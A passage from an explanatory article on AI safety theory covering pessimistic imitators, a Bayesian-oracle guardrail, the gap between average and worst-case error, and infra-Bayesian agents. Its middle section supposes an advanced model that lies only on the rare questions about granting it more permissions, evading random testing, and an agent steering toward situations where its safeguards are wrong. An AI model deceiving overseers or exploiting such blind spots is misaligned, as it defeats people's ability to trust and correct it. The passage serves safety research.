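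The claim that an agent can always get nearly maximal reward while staying close to a good imitator therefore doesn't carry over to real networks. The weaker claim, that staying close to a good imitator doesn't guarantee safety, still holds, because one way for the guarantee to fail is enough to establish it. Wyeth defends using idealised models in this way.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a replacement, a pessimistic imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. After the alarm, if the imitator keeps both hypotheses, it gives both pressing and not pressing a probability of zero, so it asks for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A limit on divergence from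 the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

A setting α determines how implausible a hypothesis must be before the imitator drops it. For 99 per cent confidence that the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, α has to be below one hundredth of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the prior weight is 2^(−100), the imitator has to retain a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, and it requests help whenever their predictions differ.

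The requests become rarer, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. But the probability could still fall as slowly as t^(−0.34), in which case it would be about 0.9 per cent at the millionth step and the total number of requests would grow without limit. Nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble of networks where a mistake could be catastrophic.

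In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to individual actions. They look for an upper bound on the probability that an action violates a safety rule under the true but unknown hypothesis. A guardrail could calculate this bound while the system is running and block any action whose bound is too high.

### Average error and rare failures

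An average error of 1 per cent can mean a small chance of error in every situation, or total failure in 1 per cent of situations and perfect performance in the rest.

| Error rate | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated in 1% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 1% |
| After a majority vote among five independent attempts | About 0.001% | 1% |
| When someone steers the system into its worst situations | 1% | 100% |

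UK AISI's alignment team hopes to prove that, with enough resources, certain training methods produce honest systems. It expects such proofs to guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random, but the team points out that in the worst case, an advanced model could choose where to fail. Suppose one question in 10,000 is about whether to give the system more permissions. A model that lied only on these questions would still be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

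For this reason, the team's plan for a safety argument includes a separate claim that being correct most of the time is enough for the intended use. The team suggests averaging over many outputs so that nothing depends on a single response. As the table shows, this works if the errors are independent, but not if they are concentrated in particular situations. Testing has a similar limitation. A hundred randomly chosen tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing a failure that affects 1 per cent of situations, and 10,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing one that affects one situation in a million.

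An optimising agent makes the problem worse because it chooses which situations arise. Suppose the imitator is badly wrong in a situation that people encounter one time in a million. The error has almost no effect on its average loss over human behaviour. But if an agent can earn extra reward in that situation, reinforcement learning may teach it to go there every time. A low average loss then guarantees very little under Li and Teng's bound for a changed mix of tasks.

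Some researchers therefore want guarantees that don't rely on averages. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* asks how likely it is that a policy that does well across a class of environments will do something very stupid in the environment where it is deployed. The answer depends on how the developer selects the policy, which environments the class contains and what the deployment environment is like.

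Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory is meant to provide a guarantee for every environment without requiring an extremely broad class of hypotheses. Its agent assumes that a deity called Murphy controls the environment and wants to maximize the agent's loss. At the one-way door, if both rooms are possible, such an agent stays put and earns 0.5 per step. It would stay even if the good room had a probability of 0.99, although going through would then earn almost twice as much on average.
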